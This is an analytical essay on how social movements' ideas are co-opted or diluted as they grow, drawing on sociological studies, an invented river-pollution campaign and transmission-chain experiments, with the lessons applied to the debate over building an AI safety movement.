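# Co-optation and dilution of ideas in growing social movements, and what they suggest for AI risk

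## What it means for a movement's idea to lose its content

As a social movement grows, its ideas spread to people who did not develop them. Companies print its words on their products, governments write them into laws, and the public repeats them. Some movements have kept their central demand through this, while in others people went on using the words long after doing so implied any commitment. This loss is usually called co-optation when opponents absorb the movement, and dilution when its ideas weaken as they spread.

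People who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have long expected their own ideas to lose their content in this way. Those ideas are roughly that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that its development should depend on evidence that it is safe. Organisers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, argued for preferring channels that preserve the nuance of its ideas and for caution with those that tend to strip it away, such as the mass media. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) coined the title word, after the environmentalists' "greenwashing", for a habit he expected to spread as AI safety attracted more money and attention. In September 2025, Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* advised against building a popular movement at all. He argued that such a movement would have to draw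 on worries about jobs, the environment and inequality, and that these neighbouring causes could take it over because they are politically more attractive. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, which reports on the debate, describes this worry as common.

Environmentalism is often cited as a warning, but people draw different lessons from it. An organiser at PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him not to let industry set the narrative. That lesson is about what happens to the idea. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues instead that environmentalism became partisan and that this made laws harder to pass. Partisanship is a real problem, but a demand can become partisan without getting any weaker.

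Some people find the same history encouraging. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, says climate politics first really shifted when the cause grew beyond scientists and experts to include school strikes, divestment campaigns and a lawsuit by elderly Swiss women. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* leans toward a similar view on AI, and suggests that a small technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. Examples won't settle the disagreement until it is clear what would count as an idea getting weaker and how to check for it.

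### A town, a river and a slogan

In *The Concept of Social Movement*, Diani (1992) compared definitions by leading scholars from four schools and found more agreement than their disputes suggested. He drew on them to define a social movement as a network of informal ties between people, groups or organisations that take the same side in a political or cultural conflict and share a sense of belonging together.

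In an invented town, a dye factory empties its waste into the river. An anglers' club, some parents and a retired chemist start a campaign for "clean water". The campaign is perhaps too small to call a movement, but it has every part of Diani's definition. The campaigners print a leaflet demanding that no untreated waste enter the river and that the council shut any outlet that fails an independent test. These two demands are the campaign's core idea. A movement's core idea is the claim or demand that its founders treated as its point, as they stated it in their own texts. A year later the factory paints "Clean water" on its delivery vans.

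The campaigners can't do much about the vans, because an informal network doesn't own its words. But the factory hasn't joined the movement. Diani argues that membership depends on whether others recognise you as a member as well as on what you call yourself, and the anglers won't recognise the factory. This is instead a case of mainstream adoption, in which institutions and people outside a movement use its words, labels or demands.

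Diani's definition also allows a movement to outlive its original idea. The anglers and the parents could stop asking about the waste and still be the same movement twenty years later, campaigning under the same banner against the same factory. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, two of the scholars Diani discusses, defined a movement as a set of opinions and beliefs, so a campaign that replaced its beliefs would arguably be a different movement.

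It helps to distinguish the word, the content and the practice. The word is "clean water", and the vans are evidence only about that. The content is what the concept requires or rules out, and in the leaflet it rules out untreated waste. The practice is what comes out of the pipe. If the campaign renames itself "Living River" and keeps the leaflet, only the word has changed. If the factory installs a treatment plant because a big customer insists on one, the practice has changed, and the slogan may have had nothing to do with it. If the townspeople come to use "clean water" for a riverbank without litter, the content has changed, even though the word is as widely used as before.

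### What the concept ruled out, then and now

A concept's content is harder to observe than its slogans, but researchers can track it by comparing two lists. The first covers everything the concept ruled out at the start, drawn from the founders' own texts, and the second covers everything it rules out now, drawn from how people currently use the word. If an item has gone and nothing has replaced it, the concept has lost that much of its content. If the concept no longer rules out anything it once did, it has lost all of its content.

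In the town, "clean water" at first ruled out two things: putting untreated waste in the river, and keeping an outlet open after it failed a test. If asked later what the phrase would forbid the factory to do, the factory's marketing manager might mention litter, while the anglers would still give the answer in the leaflet. The later list of what the phrase rules out therefore has to name who is using it, since a concept can rule out nothing in an advertisement and as much as ever at a club meeting. The best evidence that a concept still rules something out is that somebody has recently refused the label to a firm that wanted it.

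An idea can lose its core content even as its list of prohibitions grows. The town's idea of clean water, for example, might gain a dozen new prohibitions, on things like dog mess, plastic bottles and feeding the ducks, but lose the central one on factory waste.

The idea that a claim's content lies in what it excludes has a well-known precedent in Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper held that a good scientific theory is a prohibition, and, in the summary that Conversational Leadership reproduces, "The more a theory forbids, the better it is." He was referring to theories, which should risk being wrong. For a movement's demand, the list of exclusions measures how much it asks, but forbidding more doesn't make the demand better, as a campaign to ban all dyeing everywhere would show. Losing content can therefore be an improvement if the lost content was a mistake.

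One difficulty with the test is that founders often disagreed about the content from the beginning. Diani counts shared beliefs among the marks of a movement, but he adds that people can share a collective identity while holding a wide range of views, and that factional conflict can break out at any time. The leaflet forbids "untreated" waste but gives no standard for the treatment. The parents meant water that is safe for children, and the anglers meant water that trout can live in. Suppose the factory installs a plant whose outflow is harmless to children but still kills trout. The parents think they have won, while the anglers think the slogan has lost its meaning, and the leaflet's wording is consistent with both views.

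People can make a movement look diluted or intact by choosing which founder to measure it against. Nearly every movement has declined from its strictest founder's position, but hardly any has from its mildest founder's. The safer baseline is what all the founders endorsed, with their disagreements noted separately. This baseline is a little lenient and will miss some real losses.

The other difficulty is that a concept may change because its users learned something. Suppose the early campaigners also objected to the colour of the water, and the chemist then finds that the dye is harmless and a colourless solvent is killing the fish. The campaign stops objecting to the colour and starts objecting to the solvent. Although an item has gone from the list, the concept has not been diluted.

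Leicht thinks that demands about AI have to keep changing in this way. He says a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. He compares AI safety with road safety, where campaigners could move from seatbelt laws to car design to speed limits because everyone could judge their progress by the number of deaths. This suggests that we can recognise learning when the users give a reason based on evidence and the new list serves the old purpose by some measure that people accepted before the change. For the town, that measure could be a count of trout. Leicht believes that AI safety has no such measure, and if he is right, its advocates will find it hard to prove that they have learned something rather than simply given way.

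Real cases can stay ambiguous even with a good measure. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes what happened to the goal of keeping global warming to 1.5°C. The number gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but many people came to see it as a cliff edge, which the science had never supported. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to switch hastily to the message that every fraction of a degree matters. The essay treats this as the correction of an error, which seems fair. But a government can plainly miss 1.5°C, while it is hard to say what would breach "every fraction matters". The two lists show that some content was lost, but not whether the gain in accuracy was worth it.

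### Four things that can happen to "clean water"

Once the slogan has left the campaigners' hands, quite different things can go wrong with it.

- Co-optation is the absorption of a movement's people, language or demands by those it challenges, without the change it sought: the factory gives the campaign's chairwoman a paid seat on its river committee, and the waste keeps flowing.
- Dilution is the loss of a concept's content as it spreads, whether or not anyone intends it: schools and shops take up "clean water" as the name of a yearly litter-pick, and after a while hardly anyone connects it with the factory.
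- Decoupling is the formal adoption of a policy or principle while actual practice stays as it was: the council copies the leaflet's demands into a by-law and never sends anyone to test the outlet.
- Greenwashing is the use of environmental claims that give a better picture than the conduct behind them warrants: the factory advertises the willows it planted on the bank as proof that it looks after the river.

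They often occur together, but any of them can happen alone. The chairwoman can take her seat without the factory advertising anything or adopting any policy, and the rest of the town may still mean exactly what the leaflet meant. The litter-pick weakens the slogan even if the factory's owners have never heard of it, and the people responsible are the campaign's friends. The by-law is as strict as the leaflet, so anybody can see that the council isn't enforcing it, but the council may lack the money to do so and have no wish to deceive. The factory could advertise the willows in a town that never had a campaign.

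Dilution undermines greenwashing to some extent. The advertisement misleads people only as long as they expect a firm that looks after the river to keep its waste out of it. Once "clean water" rules out nothing, the slogan on the factory's vans says too little to be false. Greenwashing may still lead to dilution over the years, since people who see the slogan every morning have some reason to conclude that the factory meets it.

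### Compromise, failure and changes of goal

Campaigners sometimes mistake compromise for dilution. Suppose the campaign accepts a deal in which the factory will treat four-fifths of its waste within three years, because the alternative is closure and the loss of two hundred jobs. This is less than the leaflet demanded. The same deal can preserve the idea's content or dilute it, depending on how people talk about it afterwards. If the campaigners say that the river will be cleaner but still not clean, they have made an honest compromise, and their concept of clean water still rules out releasing the last fifth untreated. If they celebrate the deal as having achieved clean water, and a few years later nobody can say what would be wrong with releasing the last fifth, the compromise has become dilution.

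A movement can also fail without its idea losing content. The factory may win every council vote and the campaign may dissolve, but everyone who remembers the phrase "clean water" may still take it to mean what it meant in the leaflet. A dirty river is therefore weak evidence that anyone diluted the idea.

Movements also change their goals on purpose. For example, after the treatment plant opens, the members might vote to work on flood defences. That decision has a date, people who made it, and reasons that others can dispute, all of which dilution usually lacks. Members may not feel the difference. Leicht observes that a change of goal can feel like betrayal and that arguments over a new direction often end in splits, so a disappointed member's charge that the cause has sold out is weak evidence of dilution by itself.

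The takeover that Leicht fears for AI safety falls in between. In the factory example, newcomers who dislike the owner for other reasons might gradually turn the campaign towards his taxes and his treatment of his staff. Nobody would have voted for this, and the campaign might well demand more of him than before. Whether its idea had lost content would depend on whether the campaign still refused to accept untreated waste.

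## Co-optation: when a movement's opponents absorb its people, words or demands

In the invented town, a strong organisation absorbs a weak one when the factory gives the campaign's chairwoman a paid seat. The study that made co-optation a standard term in sociology described almost the reverse, in which a new government agency brought in powerful local groups and ended up serving them.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

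The US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and revive a poor farming region in the American South. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions rather than run everything from Washington, and called this the grass-roots approach. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied how this worked in practice in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure of an organization" to avert threats to its stability or existence. The definition is not limited to social movements, and it applies regardless of who benefits.

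The danger to the TVA came from the valley's agricultural establishment: the state agricultural colleges, their advisers in each county, and the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly served better-off farmers. The TVA let the colleges run its farm programme, and people who shared their outlook came to control its agricultural department. In exchange it gained local defenders, which it badly needed while private power companies were fighting its electricity business. Selznick thought the TVA gave up a lot for their support. The agricultural staff got it to cut back an early plan to keep broad strips of land around the new reservoirs in public ownership. They also set the TVA against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers.

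Selznick called this informal co-optation, because the TVA shared real power without announcing it. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders public positions, and perhaps some of the work, but keeps the decisions for itself. He included the local farmers' associations that helped carry out TVA programmes in this category, and the chairwoman's seat belongs there too. An organisation gives up little by offering a formal seat, but an informal arrangement can change it as much as it changes the outsiders.

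Later writers have disputed how gentle the process was. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA's early years, treats policy conflicts and "ruthless domination" as critical events in its development, so some of what Selznick described as absorption may have been one faction defeating another. The bargain also affected people who had no part in it. Grant argues in *TVA and Black Americans* that the TVA planned for a revived valley in which Black residents would mostly keep their subordinate economic and social positions. National and local civil rights organisations tried to change this and largely failed. An agency that co-opts people to avert threats has little reason to co-opt those who can't threaten it, so a movement that is offered a seat has probably at least worried someone.

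### Acceptance without results

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson, another American sociologist, applied the concept to outside groups that challenge people in power. According to *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994), he judged each challenge by whether the group's antagonists accepted it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Combining these two results gives four possible outcomes.

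| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as a spokesman | Full response | Co-optation |
| Not accepted | Preemption | Collapse |

If the council starts to consult the anglers about the river and the factory stops dumping waste, the campaign has won a full response. If the factory stops dumping but refuses to speak to the anglers, it has preempted them. Co-optation means the campaigners get their meetings but the factory keeps dumping. In a collapse, they get neither meetings nor an end to the dumping.

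Gamson studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. Most won both acceptance and new advantages, or neither, so few were co-opted in his sense of gaining acceptance without new advantages. This is some reason to doubt that co-optation is the usual outcome for a movement, but not a strong one, because trade unions made up a large part of the sample, as his critics complained. A union that an employer recognises can often win a contract too, while an environmental or moral campaign has no such routine way of turning recognition into gains.

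Gamson's results also don't show what happened to a group's ideas, because he asked whether its beneficiaries gained anything new. Suppose a union sets out to replace private ownership of the mills with workers' ownership, but instead wins recognition and a large pay rise. Gamson would classify this as a full response, although the mills still belong to the same people. Someone who considers workers' ownership the union's core idea could reasonably call it co-optation.

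We can learn less from the study about the causes of co-optation than its typology might suggest. Giugni notes that Gamson barely used the four outcomes in his statistical work, and mostly analysed acceptance and advantages separately. Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that successful groups tended to be centralised, bureaucratic and free of factions. Groups that used violence also did better, while groups subjected to it did worse. Steedly and Foley reanalysed the data in 1979 with methods that could weigh many factors at once. They found that the most important factor was whether a group tried to displace its antagonists, and that groups that didn't try were more successful.

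A group is easier to bargain with if it has a narrow demand, leaders who can speak for everyone in it, and no wish to remove its opponent. The same traits probably make it easier to absorb. A campaign that made co-optation impossible might therefore also leave its opponents no way to meet its demands.

Jack Goldstone went further in 1980 and challenged Gamson's main conclusion. He reanalysed Gamson's published data, but objected to how Gamson had chosen his cases and defined success. Goldstone found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded. He also fitted a model in which neither affected when it succeeded, and suggested that the timing depended on broad national crises. If he was right, a campaign that takes a seat when there is no such crisis and wins nothing might well have won nothing by staying outside, and its critics would be wrong to blame the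 seat.

Gamson replied, and the argument continued, mostly over method. In 1992 Frey and colleagues ran the analysis on three versions of the sample, one with Goldstone's changes. They still found that factions and displacement goals affected whether a group won new advantages, but they called for a model that combined strategy with the constraints around it. Fifty-three groups over 145 years are too few to settle how much strategy and constraints each contribute.

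### Community mediation and the courts

A single table also doesn't show how co-optation happens, since a group can move towards it over many years without ever obviously giving in. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) traces such a change in American community mediation. It divides the process into four stages, each with several steps, and treats co-optation as a matter of degree that can go further in some respects than in others.

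In mediation, a neutral person helps two sides reach their own settlement and has no power to impose one. The community mediation movement arose in the late 1970s among people who found the formal justice system expensive, slow and unresponsive to what individuals and neighbourhoods needed. According to Coy and Hedeen, advocates also valued community training, social justice, volunteering, empowerment and local control over how people resolve their conflicts. If two neighbours quarrelled over a barking dog, volunteers from the area would help them settle it. Ideally, the neighbourhood would also get better at handling the next quarrel without outside help.

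The courts had reasons to like some of this. A judge with a long list of minor cases could send a dispute over a barking dog to a mediation centre. The centres needed cases and money, and the courts could help with both. In 1978 the US Department of Justice funded three trial centres. Those in Atlanta and Kansas City relied heavily on referrals from the justice system, while the centre in Los Angeles tried harder to attract residents directly and handled far fewer disputes. Someone running a centre could conclude that working with the courts would bring in more cases, and still believe in local control.

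Each later step could be just as reasonable. A court that sends people to a mediator wants to know that the mediator is competent, so it may ask for qualifications. It also wants to know whether the arrangement is working, so it counts the cases that settle. Volunteers may then lack the required credentials, and a centre that spends its time teaching residents to handle conflict has few settled cases to report. Coy and Hedeen say that over about 25 years, community mediation became increasingly institutionalised and the courts co-opted it to varying degrees.

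The two lists from the town show that the movement got part of the change it sought, and that it lost mostly the part the courts had no use for. At the start, "community mediation" meant resolving disputes without years of delay and huge costs, and without leaving control of local conflicts to professionals and judges. A court programme with paid mediators can make disputes faster and less expensive to resolve while still leaving professionals and judges in control.

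It is much less clear whether mediation activists could have kept local control and still helped as many people. The early years of the Los Angeles centre are weak evidence that they couldn't, since this is only one centre. Coy and Hedeen built their model from this one movement and suggest that scholars might find it useful elsewhere "in whole or in part". Their caution seems right, because the courts had money, a steady supply of cases and a practical use for the movement's methods, and many movements face opponents who have none of these to offer.

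### Taking the words and leaving the people

Opponents can also absorb a movement's language without giving any of its members a position. Maria Stratigaki's *The Cooptation of Gender Concepts in EU Policies* (2004) describes how this happened to the phrase "reconciliation of work and family". The phrase entered EU policy as a means to equality between women and men in the labour market. It included the idea that men and women should share family responsibilities, since women could hardly compete for jobs on equal terms if they went on doing nearly all the work at home.

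In the 1990s the phrase became part of the European Employment Strategy, through which EU governments coordinated their efforts to create jobs. Stratigaki argues that its meaning shifted from sharing family responsibilities to encouraging flexible forms of employment. In the later sense, a mother reconciles work and family if she takes a part-time job so that she can collect the children and cook dinner, even if her husband does nothing. The later concept could therefore recommend an arrangement that the earlier one ruled out as a solution.

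Many women wanted part-time work, and a policy that made it easier to find may well have improved their lives, but it still left out the demand on men. It is unclear whether "opponents" is the right word for the officials responsible. They were trying to raise employment and had found a respectable phrase for what they wanted to do. Some may have believed they were promoting equality. The more innocent their motives were, the more the case resembles dilution rather than co-optation.

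The second case involves open opponents. *How the Right Usurped the Queer Agenda* (Burke and Bernstein, 2014) studies the dispute over same-sex marriage in Vermont and describes "frame co-optation", in which opponents use a movement's own language and values to argue for a different goal. Some radicals in the gay and lesbian movement had long disliked the campaign for marriage, arguing that the state should support many kinds of household instead of tying benefits to marriage. Opponents of same-sex marriage took up a version of this argument. They asked why a gay couple should receive benefits that two elderly sisters sharing a house could not, and proposed benefits that would not depend on a sexual relationship. The proposal sounded generous, and it offered a way to avoid recognising gay couples as couples.

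In the European case the words stayed the same while their content changed. The Vermont argument kept much of its content, since it still ruled out reserving benefits for married people, but it served a different purpose. Comparing what an argument rules out before and after it is co-opted would therefore miss much of the damage. A better check is whether the speaker keeps pressing the demand once the original opponent is no longer involved. Someone who cares about the two sisters will go on asking for their benefits after the legislature has dropped the subject of gay couples.

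Whether this case counts as co-optation also depends on whose movement it was. Most of the campaigners in Vermont wanted marriage, and their opponents borrowed an argument from a radical minority who had doubts about marriage. The radicals had the stronger claim to have lost their idea, because it was now being used by people who shared none of their other aims. The majority had instead lost an argument to that idea. Companies can do something similar with a product label when they help write the conditions for using it.

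Both cases resemble what the Situationist International, a group of radical artists and theorists in post-war Europe, called recuperation. The term, which first appeared in print in 1960, describes how media culture and commercial society absorb radical ideas and images and make them harmless. Critics have since applied it to punk, whose ripped jeans and mohawk haircuts went from a provocation to something people could buy in a shop. The Situationists recommended the opposite tactic, *détournement*, in which radicals turn mainstream images against the mainstream.

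Recuperation is a much broader idea than co-optation as used here. It doesn't require a particular opponent, and it applies to styles and images that never carried a demand. Companies could sell punk jeans, for example, without negotiating with punks. Stratigaki's claim is about a phrase in policy documents, and anyone can check it by comparing earlier documents with later ones. The strongest versions of the recuperation thesis hold that the ruling class can turn any protest to its own ends. Someone who believes this could probably reinterpret any success as a deeper defeat, which makes the thesis hard to falsify in Popper's sense.

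### A seat on the board and half the demand

Cases like the European phrase are fairly easy to judge because a definite requirement disappeared, but most bargains are harder. Suppose the town council gives the campaign two of the nine seats on a new river board, and the factory agrees in the same deal to treat half of its waste. The campaigners now have acceptance and some new advantages, so by Gamson's table this looks like a full response. But the other half of the waste still goes into the river untreated, and the two people who used to organise the protests now spend their time in board meetings.

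The members who voted for the deal call it a good start, and those who voted against it call it co-optation. There is some truth to the objection that "co-optation" is just the losing side's word for a compromise. Hardly anybody describes their own decision as being co-opted, and the accusation implies that the people who accepted the deal were either fools or bought. The accusation can also make failure look noble, because a group that refuses every offer never has to explain what it gained by accepting one.

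But people who recommend co-optation also use the word, so it is more than an insult invented by the losing side in such quarrels. In 1979 the management writers John Kotter and Leonard Schlesinger included it in a *Harvard Business Review* article on how to deal with employees who resist change. They advised giving a leader of the group, or someone the group respects, a key role in designing or carrying out the change. They openly said that this wasn't participation, because the managers don't want the person's advice, "merely his or her endorsement". They also warned that people may resent the trick, or that the new member may use the position to alter the plan.

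This distinction gives a rough test for the river board. If the campaign's two members can see the test results, put items on the agenda and sometimes change a decision, the board is getting advice from them. If the council only sends them the minutes afterwards and puts their names on the press release, it wants their endorsement. But the other seven members can listen to their advice and still outvote them on everything that matters.

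In *Cooptation and non-cooptation*, Markus Holdo (2019) argues that people in power sometimes have good reasons of their own to include a protest movement without trying to tame it. A movement's approval can lend legitimacy to a decision, but only if the public believes that the movement was free to refuse. If its leaders look like government employees, their approval adds much less legitimacy. An elite that needs this approval therefore has an interest in keeping the movement independent. He draws on participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget, and on the relationship between President Lyndon Johnson and the American civil rights movement.

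Martin Luther King Jr. kept such independence while he had access to the White House. He worked with President Johnson on voting rights in 1965 and led marches in Selma, Alabama, in the same months. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August. In 1967 King publicly condemned Johnson's war in Vietnam, which considerably damaged their relationship. A co-opted leader would have found it very hard to keep organising protests and then oppose the president on a new subject.

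Holdo's argument explains why co-optation isn't inevitable, but a subtler form remains possible. If a movement's approval is valuable because the movement is independent, people in power also have a reason to stage that independence. The factory's managers might welcome loud complaints from the anglers about litter at board meetings, as long as the anglers have stopped complaining about the outlet. Evidence of independence should therefore come from disputes over the core idea. King easily passes this test, since he kept marching for the vote while he was negotiating over it.

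Even a fully independent campaign may have made a bad bargain. Judging that requires knowing what would have happened if it had refused. Suppose the chairwoman believes that staying outside gave the campaign a one in three chance of stopping all the waste, and otherwise nothing. On average that is worth a third of the demand, so getting half of it is a good deal. A critic who puts the chance at two in three will think she gave away a sixth of the demand. The two may agree on what clean water means and how much they want it, and disagree only about odds that nobody can observe.

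What the factory would have done without the campaign matters just as much. If a big customer was already insisting on the treatment plant, the company gained the campaign's cooperation in return for something it was going to do anyway. The seats also affect whether the campaign wins the rest of its demand. The two members might use the factory's own data to win it in five years, but the board's rules could also forbid public criticism, and the company could realise it has nothing left to fear once the protests stop. The second outcome resembles a general pattern that Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward described in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). They argued that poor people won concessions mainly by disrupting things, and that organisers who turned to building formal organisations often gave up the disruption that had produced those concessions.

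Comparing the town with others that had similar factories and refused similar deals is difficult because towns differ, and so do the groups within them. In a critique that Giugni reports, Zelditch pointed out that the groups in Gamson's sample may not have been independent, since one group's success may depend on what happens to another. The factory may have made its offer to the anglers only because the parents were threatening to sue. The anglers' deal would then look like a reward for moderation even though the parents' threat had prompted it, and a town where everybody was moderate might have received no offer.

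Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to count. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* describes many competing typologies, covering everything from changes in participants' lives to broad political and cultural change. The river board might fail by most of these and still train two people who later run the council. On the narrower question of whether the factory co-opted the campaign, the factory's internal papers would probably be better evidence than any comparison between towns. A memo giving the cost of treating all the waste, and the date by which the directors expected to have to pay it, would come close to showing what the campaign gave up.

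## Dilution: why ideas lose content as more people carry them

As in the yearly litter-pick example, an idea can lose its content without an opponent's help. When this happens in a real movement, older members tend to blame growth, but growth brings several changes, and any of them could be the cause.

Suppose the river campaign grows from 20 members to 2,000. If this takes forty years, the main change is in size, and each newcomer has plenty of time to learn what the leaflet demands. If it takes one summer, the main problem is speed, because most of the members in September have hardly met an angler. At either pace, later members may also have different reasons for joining. The first twenty joined because the river smelled, but a later member may have joined because the mayor did. These causes need different remedies. Giving newcomers time to catch up can help a campaign that has grown too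 fast, but it won't help if they never wanted to learn.

### Size

The case against size alone is fairly weak. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, advised young movements to give growth a lot of weight relative to direct work on their cause. In 2017 he added that he had left out an important cost: larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling a movement's size may give it much less than double the value. That is a good reason to expect a large movement to be slow, but its members can still agree on what their ideas mean.

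As a movement grows, more retellings separate its members from the founders, but the number rises slowly. If everyone who hears an idea tells ten others, the third retelling reaches a thousand people and the sixth reaches a million, so an audience a thousand times bigger takes only three more retellings.

A large movement also has more trouble correcting people who misuse its terms. When the campaign had twenty members, an angler would have overheard anyone who used "clean water" to mean a tidy riverbank, and corrected them. With 2,000 members, some of this misuse would go unheard. This explanation seems plausible, but the effect of size is hard to test separately from the effect of fast growth, because most large movements were also growing quickly when people began to complain about them.

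### Speed, and a simple model of it

In a simple model, the share of members who know a movement's ideas depends on how fast the movement grows, not on how large it is. Suppose membership grows at a steady rate g, newcomers know none of the ideas when they join, everyone takes T years to learn them, and nobody leaves. The members who have learned the ideas are then those who joined at least T years ago. Membership has since grown by a factor of e^(gT), so their share of today's members is e^(-gT).

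If a movement doubles every year (g is about 0.69) and new members take two years to learn its ideas, 1,000 members become 4,000 in two years, and only the original 1,000, or 25%, have learned them. If it grows 20% a year (g is about 0.18), 1,000 members become 1,440, and the share who have learned the ideas is about 69%.

| Yearly growth | Learned, if T = 1 year | Learned, if T = 2 years | Learned, if T = 4 years |
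|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 69% | 48% |
| 50% | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 200% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The share of members who understand the ideas is the same in a movement of 400 people as in one of 4 million if both grow at the same rate. It stays constant as long as the growth rate does, and returns to 100% within T years if growth stops. In the movement that doubles every year, the number of people who understand the ideas also doubles every year. So the model predicts that a growing movement will be full of beginners, but not that its ideas will steadily fade.

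The predicted share is even lower if teaching depends on experienced members. The doubling movement has three learners for every member who has learned. If this slows teaching so that newcomers need three years, the share falls to 12.5%, and each experienced member then has seven learners, which may slow teaching further. At some point newcomers start learning the ideas from one another, and a common mistake can become what everyone learns. After that, the original idea might not return even if growth stopped completely.

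The assumption that nobody leaves is false, and turnover can dilute ideas as much as growth does. If half the members leave every year, regardless of how long they have belonged, and the same number join, the movement stays the same size. Yet only 25% of its members have been there for two years, the same share as in the movement that doubles. The dilution is much smaller if most of those who leave are beginners. Some newcomers also know the ideas before they join, from books or friends. If half of them do, the share of members who know the ideas in the doubling movement rises from 25% to 62.5%. But some people never learn the ideas, however long they stay. Sales of organic food have grown for decades, and a shopper can buy it all that time without learning what the organic movement's founders wanted.

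There is little direct evidence on how the speed of growth affects dilution. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll built a detailed model of how organisations pass on their culture that included hiring, socialisation and turnover, and used it to run computer simulations of growth, decline and mergers. Simulations can show which conditions would matter, but not how much real movements lose when they grow quickly.

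Online communities probably provide the closest thing to a test. On Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, the regulars expected trouble every September, when new university students arrived who didn't know the customs. The trouble usually passed as the students learned them. In the 1990s, commercial providers such as AOL began to bring in newcomers all year, and the regulars called the result "Eternal September".

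Lin and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of complaint in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, a study of ten Reddit communities that each received a sudden crowd of newcomers when the site added them to the default set for all its users. Across more than 45 million comments, approval votes dipped briefly and then recovered. Complaints about low quality didn't become more common, and the communities' language didn't become more like the rest of Reddit's. Strong moderation helped the communities handle the influx.

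This is decent evidence that a sudden influx needn't ruin a community. It is weaker evidence that the community's ideas survive, since votes only reflect what current members like, and newcomers may like different things. These communities also weren't campaigning for a demand that could be lost as they grew.

### What happens when people pass an idea on

In a large movement, many people get its ideas from somebody who also got them second-hand. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this kind of transmission in *Remembering* (1932) with a method he called serial reproduction. One person reads a text and later writes it down from memory, the next person reads that version and does the same, and so on. His best-known text was a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts". His British participants made it shorter and more like the stories they already knew. Canoes became boats,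 and much of the supernatural part disappeared.

*Many Mickles Make a Muckle* reports more recent experiments that rule out one possible explanation, that people merely exaggerate something already in the text. Participants in chains memorised the personalities of eight invented women and eight invented men. The women and men began with identical sets of traits, but gender stereotypes re-emerged as people passed on what they remembered.

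Mathematical models of such chains support the same expectation. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises them as showing that, when each learner sees only what the previous one produced, the chain drifts towards what the learners already expected and away from the evidence. This is a problem for movements, whose ideas usually matter because they differ from what most people think. Most people in the town already believe that litter is ugly and that individuals should clean up after themselves, so "clean water" could easily come to mean that, even if everyone in the chain were trying to be accurate.

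As people retell a warning, it can also lose facts and become more alarming. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of up to ten people in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is controversial. That person then discussed it freely with the second, the second with the third, and so on.

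The researchers identified 61 pieces of information across all the conversations. In the chain they present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. The second speaker repeated 13 of those, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also became less alike. On average, the first speaker in one chain did not mention 53% of what the first speaker in another did, and by the tenth speaker this had risen to 87%. One group ended up talking about Greenpeace protests and another about breastfeeding.

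According to the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the number of negative statements fell by about three-quarters between the first position and the tenth, and the number of positive ones by almost nine-tenths. A message that began with equal numbers of each would therefore end up about 69% negative, despite containing far fewer negative statements. Listeners' opinions of the danger moved towards the tone of what they had heard, with a correlation of 0.55. Speakers also tended to shift the message towards their own opinion, but that link was weaker.

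Retelling doesn't always make a message more alarming. The participants were already rather worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics. In the researchers' simulations, the message moved towards what the group already believed, so a group of unworried people would make it more reassuring. As a movement's warning about a danger spreads, one audience could therefore become more frightened and another more relaxed, with neither able to say what the movement wants done.

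In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran a similar experiment with written messages, using 154 people in 14 chains. Half the chains were about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read articles with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain, while those about food additives did not. Jagiello and Hills conclude that the effect is stronger for dreaded risks. However, the difference between the two trends was not significant, so the evidence that messages about nuclear energy became more negative is stronger than the evidence that the two topics differ.

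### Going back to the original text

Most movements have a text from the founders that anyone can read, which the later people in these chains lacked. After the first two positions in the triclosan chains, a piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each retelling. At that rate, about 11% of the pieces would survive ten retellings. If ten people each read the original and retold it once, each would keep about 80%, and they would probably forget different pieces. Their mistakes couldn't build on one another, and a listener who doubted a retelling could check it against the original.

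Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, measured this advantage directly. They had online workers shorten 16 abstracts from a medical journal, each about 2,000 characters long, to 64 characters in five steps. One group worked in chains, where each worker saw only the previous summary. A comparison group wrote summaries of the same lengths from the original abstract, so any difference between the groups came from retelling rather than shortening.

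At the same length, the chains got the study's main conclusion right about 25 percentage points less often. Less important details, such as who had taken part, tended to take its place. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that this association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. The last summary in the chain contradicted the abstract. This pattern is worrying because a movement's core idea is more like a study's conclusion than a detail about its participants.

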